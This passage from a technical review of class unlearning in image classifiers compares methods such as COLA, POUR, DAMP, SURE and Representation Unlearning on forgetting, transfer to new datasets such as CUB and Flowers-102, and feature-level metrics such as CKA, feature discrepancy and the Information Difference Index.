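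This account is conjecture. If training drove the contrastive loss to its minimum, the features of all the forget images would point in the same direction, and the differences between species would disappear too. The CUB results suggest this did not happen, but nobody has measured the shift.

### Why transfer may exceed the original's

A shared shift could explain why accuracy on CUB did not fall, but not why it rose. With 2,358 test images, the standard error of one accuracy is about one point, so a gain of 2.5 points is not strong evidence of a real improvement. But contrastive unlearning gained 3.7 points after the bird removal and 7.4 after the random removal, and all seven settings of Erase at the Core beat the original model on CUB after the random removal. The choice of test images alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. However, all these models start from the same original, so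 if it happened to be poor on birds, all of them would look better by comparison.

Extra training could also explain the gains, since both methods continue to train on the retained images. After random removal, SCRUB, SCAR, pseudo-labelling and DELETE also beat the original model on CUB, by 0.9 to 3.5 points, so small gains do not require a contrastive loss. But none of the four did so after the bird removal. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the retain set alone, accuracy on CUB fell in both cases. More training on retained images therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself, although the settings differed.

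A third explanation concerns how tightly a network packs together the features of images in the same class. Training rewards a classifier for making these features similar. Tighter packing can help with the original classes but discard differences within each class that a new task may need. If ImageNet training squeezes several species of sparrow into one cluster, loosening the cluster could help the network tell them apart on CUB.

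Some results fit this. COLA deliberately tightens the retained clusters, and DUCK holds retained images close to their class centres. Both lowered accuracy on CUB in both experiments. One of the alternative settings for Erase at the Core scored 64.7% on Office-Home, far below the original, but 48.7% on CUB, well above it. This trade-off is consistent with a loss of broad category structure and a gain in fine detail.

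Other results fit this explanation less well. Contrastive unlearning gained on CUB without losing anything on Office-Home. If looser *bird* clusters were the cause, the gain should also be largest when the birds are in the forget set. For contrastive unlearning, that gain was only half as large as the gain after random removal, when the forget set would have held about six bird classes. Looser clusters in general could still be the cause, but Lee and colleagues do not report how tight the clusters are in each encoder, which would be the obvious check.

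The gain may also come from the k-NN test. Both methods train on vectors rescaled to length 1 and compare them by cosine, the measure k-NN also uses. Ordinary classifier training has no such step. Unlearning could therefore have made information about birds easier for k-NN to use without adding any. A linear probe on the original and unlearned encoders would help to separate these possibilities. If its accuracy were no higher on the unlearned encoder, the original probably already contained the information.

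The rise above the original model's accuracy, observed with ResNet-50, is still unexplained and did not occur with Swin-Tiny. With Swin-Tiny and random removal, accuracy on CUB fell from 74.4% to 64.3% for contrastive unlearning and to 61.5% for Erase at the Core, while retraining left it unchanged. (For this network, Erase at the Core used cross-entropy only at the final head.) The finding is uncertain even for ResNet-50, because Kim and colleagues measured 13.7% on CUB for contrastive unlearning after removing the related classes. The safest conclusion is that these losses do not reliably remove features that a retrained model would not have learned.

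### COLA

COLA stands for "collapse and align". The collapse phase applies a supervised contrastive loss to the retained images only, so that each retained class forms a tighter cluster. Jeon and colleagues expect the forget images to fall into these clusters as they shrink, because no loss keeps the forget images together any longer. They chose this over scattering the forget images directly because scattering could harm the model. The align phase trains the whole network on the retained images with cross-entropy, so that the head fits the altered features.

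*CoUn* similarly applies contrastive and supervised learning only to retained data. It starts from the observation that a retrained model classifies forget images by their similarity to retained ones.

Jeon and colleagues evaluated COLA on the datasets the models were trained on. Removing five ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50 took 171 minutes with COLA and 2,662 minutes with retraining. The COLA model's test accuracy on the remaining classes was slightly higher than the retrained model's. The transfer results come from Lee and colleagues.

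After unlearning the bird classes, COLA scored 28.9% on CUB, a drop about 70% as large as the one retraining causes. It stayed within 0.6 points of the retrained model on Office-Home and within 0.3 on DomainNet-126. No other method compared came closer to the retrained model on the three datasets together. SCRUB was closer on CUB but lost eight points on Office-Home. DUCK's drop on CUB was almost the same as COLA's, but it was slightly further from the retrained model on the other two datasets.

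COLA looks much worse by the measures that Lee and colleagues emphasise. Its CKA with the original model was 85.6, compared with 77.9 for Erase at the Core, and it also did worse on the Information Difference Index. In transfer to CUB with Swin-Tiny, COLA lost 14.6 points after random removal, while retraining lost none.

### Class-mean classifiers

Gao and colleagues try to prevent the head from absorbing the change. At the start of every epoch, they discard its weights and replace the row for class k with

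w_k = (μ_k − μ̄) / ‖μ_k − μ̄‖

where μ_k is the average feature vector of the class and μ̄ is the average of all the class means. They then freeze the head and train only the encoder, using an existing unlearning loss such as random labelling. The head can't turn away from the goldfinches, because at the next epoch its goldfinch row will point at them again. As long as goldfinches form a distinct cluster, the network will continue to recognise them.

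Forgetting therefore becomes harder, but the output is a more reliable guide to the features. The table shows test accuracies (%) for a ResNet-18 after unlearning ten CIFAR-100 classes. The last two columns come from linear probes trained on all 100 classes. UNSIR first trains the model on noise designed to damage recognition of the removed classes, then repairs it with retained images.

| Model | Forget accuracy, output | Forget accuracy, probe | Retain accuracy, probe |
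|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 60.9 | 69.3 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Random labelling with class means | 54.4 | 66.4 | 75.0 |
| UNSIR | 14.6 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| UNSIR with class means | 9.2 | 21.0 | 72.5 |

The effect on UNSIR is large, but random labelling with class means still recognises more than half of the removed images. Gao and colleagues write that their versions "consistently" have lower probe accuracy on forgotten classes than the retrained model. In their own figures, the accuracy is lower in 19 of 30 comparisons, including all six for UNSIR but only two of six for random labelling.

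Aiming for a lower accuracy than the retrained model's is also different from aiming to match it. A probe recognises many of the removed classes even from the retrained network's features. Gao and colleagues regard this transferability as an obstacle and suggest that a method could outperform retraining by being less transferable. That may be the right aim for someone who wants a class to be unrecognisable, but someone who wants to reuse the encoder could lose features that the retained images would have taught it anyway. Gao and colleagues tested the probes only on the original datasets, so the effect on new tasks is unknown.

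### Removing directions

*POUR* treats a class as a direction in feature space and deletes it. If w is the head's row for the class, the new features are

z′ = (I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖²) z

This subtracts the part of z that lies along w. In the earlier example of neural collapse, three classes had means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the direction of the first class moves the means to (0, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The removed class ends up at the origin, where every class gets the same score, and the other two are as far apart in angle as possible. *POUR* proves that, for any number of classes, the remaining means form a smaller arrangement of the same regular kind.

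The simplest version, POUR-P, applies the projection after the encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged. POUR-D then trains the encoder to produce the projected features itself. It minimises the squared difference between the encoder's features and the projected features on forget images, and needs no retained images.

The projection removes one direction per class, which in ResNet-50 would be one out of 2,048. Bird species probably differ along many others, so there is little reason to expect a fall on CUB like the one that retraining causes. *POUR* highlights experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. PathMNIST's external test set has the same tissue types in images from a different source, so it doesn't test transfer to new classes.

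DAMP edits weights throughout the network, without any gradient training. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, first compute the average features of every class at five depths. From the average of the removed class, they subtract everything that some combination of the retained averages can reproduce. If the retained averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the removed class has (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), the remainder is (0, 0, 0.5). Rescaled to length 1, it gives the direction q = (0, 0, 1). They then change the weights W of the next layer to

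W′ = W (I − α qqᵀ)

so that the layer responds less to that direction. The strength α depends on depth and on how well a simple classifier can separate forget images from retained ones at that point:

α = (2a − 1) × (stage number / number of stages)

where a is that classifier's accuracy. At stage 4 of 5 with an accuracy of 90%, α is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For several classes, the method removes all their directions together.

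In principle, this comes closer than *POUR* to what retraining does, because it spares features that the removed class shares with retained ones. A network retrained without goldfinches would still learn about wings from other birds. But if a layer has fewer feature dimensions than there are retained classes, combinations of those classes' averages may reproduce any vector, which leaves no direction to remove. That could happen in the early layers of an ImageNet network with 900 retained classes.

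Hatami and colleagues tested DAMP on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It reduced forget accuracy to zero throughout, but its effect on the remaining classes varied. On Tiny ImageNet, removing 5% of the classes lowered a small network's accuracy on the rest from 54.8% to 34.7%, while a ResNet-18 lost only about one percentage point. In the main experiments, they compared the features with those of a retrained network and included some examples of image segmentation, but they did not test the encoder on a new classification dataset.

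### Hiding which images were in training

SURE adapts a technique for making a network's features independent of where its images come from. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, add a small second classifier that looks at the features and guesses whether an image comes from the forget set or from a validation set that the network never trained on. The two parts then train against each other:

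second classifier: minimise L_guess

encoder: minimise L_class − λ L_guess

L_guess is the loss on the guesses, L_class is the usual classification loss on the retained images, and λ sets the balance between them. The encoder's minus sign comes from a gradient reversal layer, which passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. Training succeeds when the second classifier can no longer distinguish the two groups.

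In the SURE experiments, the validation images come from the same distribution as the forget images. If the deleted class were goldfinches, SURE would make the features of the training goldfinches resemble those of goldfinches the network has never seen. That hides which photographs were in the training set, but it gives the encoder no direct reason to stop separating goldfinches from house finches. Any loss of bird features would have to come from continued training on the retained classes. The objective is well suited to SURE's purpose, which is to resist membership inference attacks on the features.

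Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues evaluate the removal of whole classes as well as individual images. They measure running time, accuracy on the original dataset, membership inference and the distance between weights, but not transfer to new tasks.

### Adding a layer after the encoder

*Representation Unlearning* leaves all the original weights alone and trains a small map f between the encoder and the head. With access to retained images, f is a single linear layer. It minimises

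½ average ‖z_r − f(z_r)‖² + β · ½ average ‖z − f(z_f)‖²

where z_r is the feature vector of a retained image, z_f that of a forget image and z that of any training image. β is 0.001. The first term leaves retained images where they are. The second is smallest when f sends every forget image to the average of the whole training set, since that is the point with the lowest mean squared distance to all the others.

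On Tiny ImageNet, *Representation Unlearning* removed ten classes 233 times faster than retraining, with a forget accuracy of 0.6% and a loss of only one point of accuracy on the remaining classes. A variant that needs no retained images replaces the class averages with the rows of the classifier head's weight matrix. It was 757 times faster than retraining but lost eight points on the remaining classes.

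*Representation Unlearning* reports results on the original datasets and no downstream test. Anyone who receives the encoder itself gets the same features as before unlearning, so the k-NN gap is unchanged. The paper acknowledges that these features still encode the forget set and limits its claims to services that expose only the mapped features. It is unknown how well the mapped features would work on a new task. The map is trained only on images from the original dataset, and its objective does not specify how to map images of new classes, such as a bird species the network has never seen.

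## Features that retraining learns and unlearning misses

The methods so far all try to remove something from the encoder. Retraining on fewer classes can also add features that the original network never learned, and an unlearned model must learn these too to match the retrained one. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that this can happen and compare eight unlearning methods with retraining. Most of the unlearned encoders they tested transferred clearly worse than the retrained one. Gao and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the features of the removed classes survive unlearning.

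### Identical outputs, different features

Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model give identical outputs on N images. Their features may still differ, and the difference can show up as soon as someone trains the heads further. Write each model as f(x) = W h(x), leaving out the head's constant. One gradient step on the head alone, using image i, gives

W⁺ = W − η e_i h(x_i)ᵀ

where η is the step size and e_i is the error in the output, which for cross-entropy is p − t. The output for another image j then changes by −η e_i (h(x_i) · h(x_j)). The two models start with the same outputs, so they have the same errors, and any disagreement after the step must come from the dot products. Proposition 3.1 adds up the disagreements over all N possible steps:

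Σ_i ‖F⁺_retrained,i − F⁺_unlearned,i‖² / (η²‖e_i‖²) = ‖K_retrained − K_unlearned‖²

Here F⁺_i holds a model's outputs on all N images after a step on image i, K is the encoder's Gram matrix (the table of dot products that CKA uses), and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Centring the Gram matrices, as CKA does, can only reduce the right-hand side, so the centred difference is a lower bound on the disagreement.

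For example, suppose each model outputs a single score. The retrained encoder maps an orchid to the features (1, 0) and a tulip to (0, 1), and its head is (1, 1). The unlearned encoder maps both images to (1, 0), and its head is (1, 0). Both models give both flowers a score of 1. One training step on the orchid, with η = 0.5 and an error of −1 (its score is too low), changes the retrained head to (1.5, 1), so the orchid scores 1.5 and the tulip still scores 1. The same step changes the unlearned head to (1.5, 0), so both flowers score 1.5.

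The retrained Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the unlearned one has ones everywhere. The two matrices differ by 1 in two entries, so the right-hand side is 2. On the left-hand side, the step on the orchid contributes 0.5² / (0.5² × 1²) = 1, and the same step on the tulip contributes another 1.

Dolgova and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of agreement, in which differences between the two encoders don't affect the output of the unlearned model's head. If these differences still have no effect after updates on images whose features span the whole feature space, the encoders must be identical.

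However, the proposition covers only a single step, and some of the differences it includes would disappear with longer training. For example, doubling every feature and halving the head's weights leaves the outputs unchanged but quadruples the Gram matrix, so the first step changes the outputs four times as much. A new head trained for long enough could reach the same predictions from either set of features.

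### A small deletion that adds a feature

Dolgova and colleagues then construct a dataset in which deleting a tiny share of the examples makes a retrained model learn a new feature. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and three input numbers. The first is a *shortcut* equal to c·y, where c is a positive constant, so it reveals the label in every example. The other two are random signs, z₁ and z₂, multiplied by a scaling factor. The product z₁z₂ is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ, which is the XOR (exclusive or) pattern, in which neither sign is predictive on its own.

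| | Share of the data | Shortcut | Label | Scaling of the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 1 − ε | c·y | z₁z₂ | √ε |
| Forget set | ε | c·y | −z₁z₂ | √(1 − ε) |

The product of the signs predicts the label in the retain set and the opposite of the label in the forget set. If ε is 0.01, each retained example supports the XOR feature with a strength of 0.01, and each forgotten example opposes it with a strength of 0.99. These contributions average to zero: 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

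The network is f = a·s + ½(u·z̃)² − ½(v·z̃)², where s is the shortcut, z̃ is the scaled pair of signs, and a, u and v are the weights. The two squared terms can represent the XOR feature, but they start out equal and cancel. Training on the full data never separates them, so the network relies on the shortcut alone. Without the forget set, nothing opposes the XOR feature. The vectors u and v move apart. The shortcut's weight also increases, but u and v grow exponentially relative to it, so the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the XOR feature's strength tends to zero. (Strength means the variance that a feature contributes to the representation.)

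Random labelling does not reproduce this change. The same ratio tends to (1 − ε)/(2ε), or 49.5 when ε is 0.01, so the shortcut remains dominant. This is because random labels push the network's output towards zero on the forget set. The shortcut and the XOR feature predict opposite labels there, so the network can reach zero by balancing them. Adding ordinary training on the retain set gives the same limit.

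Gradient ascent eventually matches the retrained ratio, but it starts slowly. The full model is very confident about the forget examples, so its loss on them is almost flat. As the shortcut gets stronger or the initial weights get smaller, the time gradient ascent needs approaches the retraining time.

The construction needs a three-input network, squared terms that start exactly equal, and a forget set whose influence exactly cancels the retain set's. With ε = 0.01, the product of the two scaled signs is 99 times as large in a forgotten example as in a retained one. If the balance were slightly off, the full model would also learn the XOR feature, at least weakly. The theorems show that a small deletion can require new features, but not how often this happens in ordinary image datasets.

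### Measuring what is missing

To look for missing features in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues need a way to decide whether two networks have the same feature. They build on *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), by Jiang, Baek and Kolter, and treat a feature as a pattern of responses across a set of images, not as one particular number in the feature vector. The measurement has five steps:

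1. Run the same images through 20 retrained models and centre each model's features.
2. Split each model's features into principal components. Each component has a response for every image and an overall strength. In the main experiment, they keep the 75 strongest.
3. Group components from different models whose responses are strongly correlated. Each group counts as one feature, with an average response c_t and an average strength w_t.
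4. For each feature, find the component in any of the 20 *unlearned* models that correlates with it most closely, and call this correlation ρ_t, ignoring its sign.
5. Convert the correlation into a penalty, d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²), where γ is the correlation that counts as a full match.

The *directional feature discrepancy* is then

D = √(Σ (w_t d_t)²) / √(Σ w_t²)

D is 0 if every retrained feature has a full match and 1 if none has any match. Suppose two features have strengths 4 and 3. If the unlearned models fully match the stronger one and reach 60% of the threshold on the weaker one, the penalties are 0 and 0.8, and D is 2.4/5 = 0.48. If the same shortfall is on the stronger feature instead, D is 3.2/5 = 0.64. With the two sets of models swapped, D measures the features that the unlearned models have and the retrained ones lack.

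CKA uses the same quantities but combines them into one symmetric score, so it cannot distinguish missing features from extra ones. It is also usually used to compare single models. Dolgova and colleagues found that separate retraining runs of ResNet-56, a small convolutional network, had fairly low CKA with each other. Models unlearned with one method, AMUN, matched the chosen retrained model about as well as another retrained model did, or slightly better.

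The discrepancy is lenient in that a feature needs a good match in only one of the 20 unlearned models, and the match counts even if the features differ in strength. A separate check found that matched features often differed considerably in strength, especially on forget images. The threshold γ is also partly a matter of choice, although the relationship between the discrepancy and transfer was similar across the values tested.

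### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. Dolgova and colleagues removed one class from each group, a fifth of the training data in total. They produced 20 models per method from different random seeds.

The eight methods included fine-tuning, random labelling, NegGrad+, SalUn and *Representation Unlearning*, which adds a map after the encoder. Another, LTD, comes from Dolgova and Stich's earlier work on damage near the removed classes. AMUN trains on adversarial forget images, altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set and adjusts them accordingly.

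On CIFAR-100 images, the retrained model lost some of the original model's features and gained new ones to a similar extent, so deletion can lead to new features outside the XOR construction too. None of the unlearning methods came close to the retrained model's features on the forget images, though some changed the original features substantially. Influence unlearning barely changed them, and its model still classified every forget image correctly, so by the usual standard it had not unlearned anything.

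*Representation Unlearning* came closest to retraining on ordinary accuracy measures, with 2.8% forget accuracy and test accuracy within 0.2 points of retraining. However, it had the largest feature discrepancy on the forget images.

Dolgova and colleagues also tested whether such differences matter when training resumes. They froze each encoder, trained a new head on the retain set and half of the forget images, and measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Influence unlearning and the original model formed a separate cluster. Among the other methods, those with larger feature discrepancies had accuracies further from the retrained model's, some higher and some lower.

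### Transfer to flowers and pets

For the transfer test, Dolgova and colleagues trained a new linear head on each frozen encoder, using Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original model 89.7%. The table shows results for the unlearned models, with accuracies in per cent. The first two columns give measurements on CIFAR-100 training images, and the third gives the directional discrepancy on Flowers-102 images.

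| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Missing features | Flowers-102 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| *Representation Unlearning* | 100.0 | 2.8 | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| LTD | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.099 | 85.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| SalUn | 94.9 | 0.9 | 0.134 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 0.3 | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| AMUN | 93.7 | 2.1 | 0.151 | 78.0 |
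| Random labelling | 93.3 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 75.5 |

The seven methods that did forget the class scored 4.7 to 14.8 points lower than retraining. Methods that missed more of the features learned by retraining generally transferred worse (the rank correlation, calculated from these figures, is −0.93), with NegGrad+ the main exception. Dolgova and colleagues found the same relationship on Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog, and influence unlearning again stayed closest to retraining.

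However, retain accuracy predicts the Flowers-102 results at least as well. Ranking the eight methods by retain accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by transfer accuracy, apart from a tie at 100%. With only eight methods, this could be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the loss is general damage to the network, which an ordinary accuracy measurement would also have detected.

The original model's score supports the same conclusion. Its discrepancy on the flower images was only 0.049, some of which may be normal variation between training runs, so it already had nearly all the features that the retrained model used for flowers. When SalUn or random labelling loses 10 or 15 points, this is mostly because it removes features the original had, not because it fails to learn new ones. On this evidence, the Flowers-102 results are not a real-world case of the XOR theorem.

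Many of those features probably came from pretraining. Dolgova and colleagues took a ViT-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs, using all 100 classes for the original model and 80 for the retrained one. The retrained model's pretraining data therefore very likely included pictures of the removed classes. CIFAR-100 alone would be a poor source of flower features, judging by how badly Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks transferred to other datasets.

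Unlearning may have overwritten some of these pretrained features. The peak learning rate for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 was 0.00005, while the search for a learning rate for unlearning started at 0.0001, although the rates are not strictly comparable if the optimisers differed. After five epochs of fine-tuning on retained images, accuracy on those images was 94.1%, whereas the original model would have classified practically all of them correctly. Training on the same images with small steps should not lower accuracy on them, so the steps may have been too large.

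### Putting the missing features back

To test whether missing features cause the loss or only correlate with it, Dolgova and colleagues restored them. They paired each unlearned model with the retrained model from the same seed and identified the retrained model's features that the unlearned model lacked. For every image, they appended the retrained model's responses for those features to the unlearned model's feature vector. They added the features in four stages, covering at least a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the measured discrepancy, and trained a new head at each stage.

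With SalUn, appending the responses of the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on both Flowers-102 and Pets. LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+ also moved closer to the retrained model. As a control, Dolgova and colleagues appended the same number of random responses, which did not have the same effect.

The random-response control is weaker than it looks because it adds no new information. Each random response is a projection of the unlearned model's own features onto a random direction, which a linear head can already compute from those features. The real intervention adds information from a second, better encoder. If most of the retrained features count as at least partly missing, the final stage gives the new head much of the retrained encoder. A more informative control would append retrained features that the unlearned model already matches. If those helped much less, the gain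 would depend on the missing features in particular.

The relearning test had a better control. In it, Dolgova and colleagues also removed features that the unlearned model had and the retrained model lacked. With SalUn, removing these features and adding random ones brought the unlearned model somewhat closer to the retrained one, but adding the missing retrained features instead brought it closer still. With AMUN, adding random features moved the model further away, while adding the missing ones moved it closer.

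These interventions can only diagnose a problem, because they require the retrained model, and anyone who has that model has no need to repair the unlearned one.

### Why some ImageNet results point the other way

None of the eight unlearned models beat retraining on Flowers-102. But on ImageNet with the bird-like classes removed, Kim and colleagues' pseudo-labelled encoder beat the retrained one by 13.4 points on CUB.

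The choice of classes probably explains most of this. The encoder retrained without the bird-like classes lacked features that CUB needs, so pseudo-labelling did better because it barely changed the original encoder. Dolgova and colleagues removed only one of CIFAR-100's five flower classes, and retraining did not reduce performance on Flowers-102. An unchanged encoder could therefore only match the retrained one, and a damaged encoder was bound to do worse. Pets has even less overlap with the removed classes, because CIFAR-100 contains no cats or dogs.

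Pretraining also helps the retrained ViT-Tiny recognise flowers. It started with features from a much larger dataset and kept enough of them for this task, whereas Kim and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 learned only from the retain set. Lee and colleagues found similar results for Swin-Tiny on CUB, where several unlearning methods reduced performance but retraining did not.

The type of probe is a less likely explanation. A linear head can use faint features that k-NN misses, so it should make a damaged encoder look better.

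Dolgova and colleagues did not test pseudo-labelling, so the results also disagree less than the comparison with that method suggests. Random labelling and SalUn transferred much worse than retraining in both experiments. The results conflict most clearly on fine-tuning. After random removal on ImageNet, it scored about two points above the retrained model on CUB, but on Flowers-102 it scored nearly 11 points below. The more aggressive training steps on CIFAR-100 could account for that.

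Pretraining cannot fully explain these results, however. Dolgova and colleagues repeated the class removal with a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, without describing any pretraining, and again found methods with similar output accuracies but quite different features. They found the same when they deleted just 4.64% of the training images, which showed sea animals with blue borders or plants with green ones. When they removed one digit from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, most methods kept features close to the original ones. That experiment used a ViT-Tiny trained from scratch, so a lack of change in the encoder is not unique to ImageNet.

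Pretraining also makes it less clear what an unlearned model should match. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that when the original model was trained in stages, matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for *local* unlearning methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues' ViT-Tiny was pretrained and then fine-tuned, and they repeated only the fine-tuning without the removed classes. Their reference model therefore shows how fine-tuning on fewer classes affects a pretrained encoder. To show what the encoder would be like if it had never seen those classes, they would also have to repeat the pretraining without them.

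## Why forgetting and transferability are separate tests

Low forget accuracy and a small k-NN gap do not imply each other. Editing the head alone can bring forget accuracy to zero without changing the gap, because the gap depends only on the encoder. Conversely, the original model has forgotten nothing, but its gap after random removal is only a few points.

### Four combinations of forgetting and transfer

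Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from ResNet-50, and their results fill all four cells of a two-by-two table of forgetting and transferability. The percentages are forget accuracy on training images, and the gaps are averages over the three downstream datasets.

| | Small k-NN gap | Large k-NN gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy below 5% | DUCK: 0.9%, 1.8 points | Gradient ascent: 1.5%, 38.0 points |
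| Forget accuracy above 5% | Fine-tuning: 9.9%, 1.2 points | SalUn: 10.4%, 35.7 points |

The 5% line is arbitrary, and a forget accuracy of 10% is far below the original model's 79.2%, so fine-tuning and SalUn did partly forget the class. The original model would also go in the lower left cell, with an average gap of 3.8 points. Pseudo-labelling has the same average gap but a forget accuracy of 1.0%.

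Fine-tuning ranks first of the nine methods on transfer, with the smallest gap, but eighth on forget accuracy. The rank correlation between forget accuracy and the average gap across the nine methods is 0.10 (calculated from the published figures). Nine methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but neither measure could substitute for the other in this comparison.

Lee and colleagues tested the same methods with settings they chose themselves. They also found all four combinations, though some methods fell into different combinations than before. Pseudo-labelling had a forget accuracy of 0.6% and an average gap of 1.4 points. The corresponding figures were 4.3% and 35.7 points for random labelling, 23.3% and 31.8 points for SalUn, and 5.2% and 2.4 points for SCAR, whose forgetting only just counts as incomplete.

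Kim and colleagues take the harmonic mean of their output score and a feature score, which is CKA multiplied by one minus the k-NN gap. By their formulas, the original model would get about 0.05 for its outputs, 0.81 for its features and 0.09 overall. The overall score is therefore low for a model that has forgotten nothing, but the feature score alone is higher for that model than for contrastive unlearning, which gets 0.78.

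### Whether the removed classes survive in the features

A third test is whether someone could train a new head to recognise the removed classes. Gao and colleagues trained their linear probes on the full dataset, including the labelled images of the removed classes. The table shows the probes' accuracy (%) on unseen images of those classes, with ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet.

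| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 1 class removed | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random labelling | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

The unlearned models in the table labelled at most 5.5% of these images correctly with their own classification heads. A new linear layer restored most of the lost accuracy.

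The removed class can also be recovered from models retrained without it. A network trained on nine classes learns features, such as wheels, fur and sky, that can separate most images of a tenth. Recoverability therefore does not prove that unlearning failed, and it should be compared with the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, random labelling leaves the removed class 15 points more recoverable than retraining does, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ leave it less recoverable. On Tiny-ImageNet, all four methods leave it at least 24 points more recoverable than retraining does.

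The retrained model's probe accuracy depends on how many related classes remain. It falls from 77.4% to 67.3% when three CIFAR-10 classes are missing instead of one. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model oddly reaches 85.2%, ten points above the original model. This is very unlikely to mean that it retains more information about the class. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, and a probe can gain accuracy on one class by predicting it more often, at the expense of similar classes.

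The results also depend on the probe. Gao and colleagues also assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. On CIFAR-10, this method correctly classified 47.1% of the removed class's images with the retrained encoder, 80.3% with random labelling and 93.7% with SalUn. A boundary can separate the removed class from the others in the retrained encoder's features, but the class's images don't cluster closely together.

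Training the new head on scarce data has a similar effect. Jeon and colleagues trained new heads on a random 2% of CIFAR-10, about 100 images per class. The retrained model's new head recognised no more than 41% of the removed class, while those for SalUn, random labelling and Bad-T all exceeded 82%. Bad-T trains the network to imitate an incompetent teacher on the images to be forgotten. A head trained on few labels has to rely on features that are already well organised, so it is probably better at telling leftover knowledge from general transfer.

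### Two scores with different targets

The Knowledge Retention score and the Information Difference Index both measure what the features still hold, but they define success differently.

The Knowledge Retention score comes from *ESC* (2025), a paper on deleting knowledge from encoders. Kim and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder. Cai and colleagues report it separately for the removed and remaining classes. Success means low accuracy on the removed classes and high accuracy on the others. A model retrained without the removed classes is judged by the same standard, and it does badly whenever its general features let the new classifier recognise a removed class.

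The Information Difference Index (IDI) takes the retrained model as its zero point. Let Y be 1 for a forget image and 0 for a retained one, and let I(m, l) be the mutual information between Y and the output of layer l in model m. Mutual information measures how much a layer's output reduces the uncertainty about Y. Then

IDI = Σ [I(unlearned, l) − I(retrained, l)] / Σ [I(original, l) − I(retrained, l)]

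where both sums run over the last few blocks of the encoder. Suppose the mutual information in two blocks is 0.45 and 0.45 for the original model, 0.43 and 0.37 for the retrained one, and 0.44 and 0.40 for an unlearned one. The unlearned model exceeds the retrained one by 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, and the original exceeds it by 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, so the IDI is 0.4.

Jeon and colleagues estimate each value by freezing the network up to layer l, resetting the later layers to random weights and training those layers to distinguish forget images from retained ones. Computing an IDI is therefore much like running a series of nonlinear probes. An IDI of zero indicates successful unlearning, while networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100. Under Knowledge Retention, a low score on removed classes is good, but an IDI far below zero is a failure.

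When the forget set contains many classes, the IDI doesn't measure whether the encoder still distinguishes one removed class from another, because Y records only whether an image belongs to the forget set. This might help explain how Erase at the Core, which had an IDI near zero after random removal, could beat the original model on CUB when the birds were removed.

The table adds the IDI to two other results from Lee and colleagues' random removal of 100 classes.

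| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Average k-NN gap (points) | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| COLA | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Erase at the Core | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| Random labelling | 4.3 | 35.7 | 0.51 |

Random labelling ruined the encoder for other tasks, yet the encoder kept half of the extra information that separates forget images from retained ones. COLA transfers much like the retrained model but has kept most of that information. So damage to transfer is no evidence that the removed classes are gone, and good transfer is no evidence that they remain. (The COLA result also depends on the experiment. Jeon and colleagues measured an IDI of 0.04 after removing five ImageNet classes.)

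### Comparing with several retrained models

Retraining twice gives two different encoders, so some distance from any single retrained model is normal. To measure how much, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without one class and compared every pair with CKA. On images of the removed class, the average similarity was 0.80, with a reference interval from 0.78 to 0.84. An additional retrained network, held out as a check, fell inside the interval.

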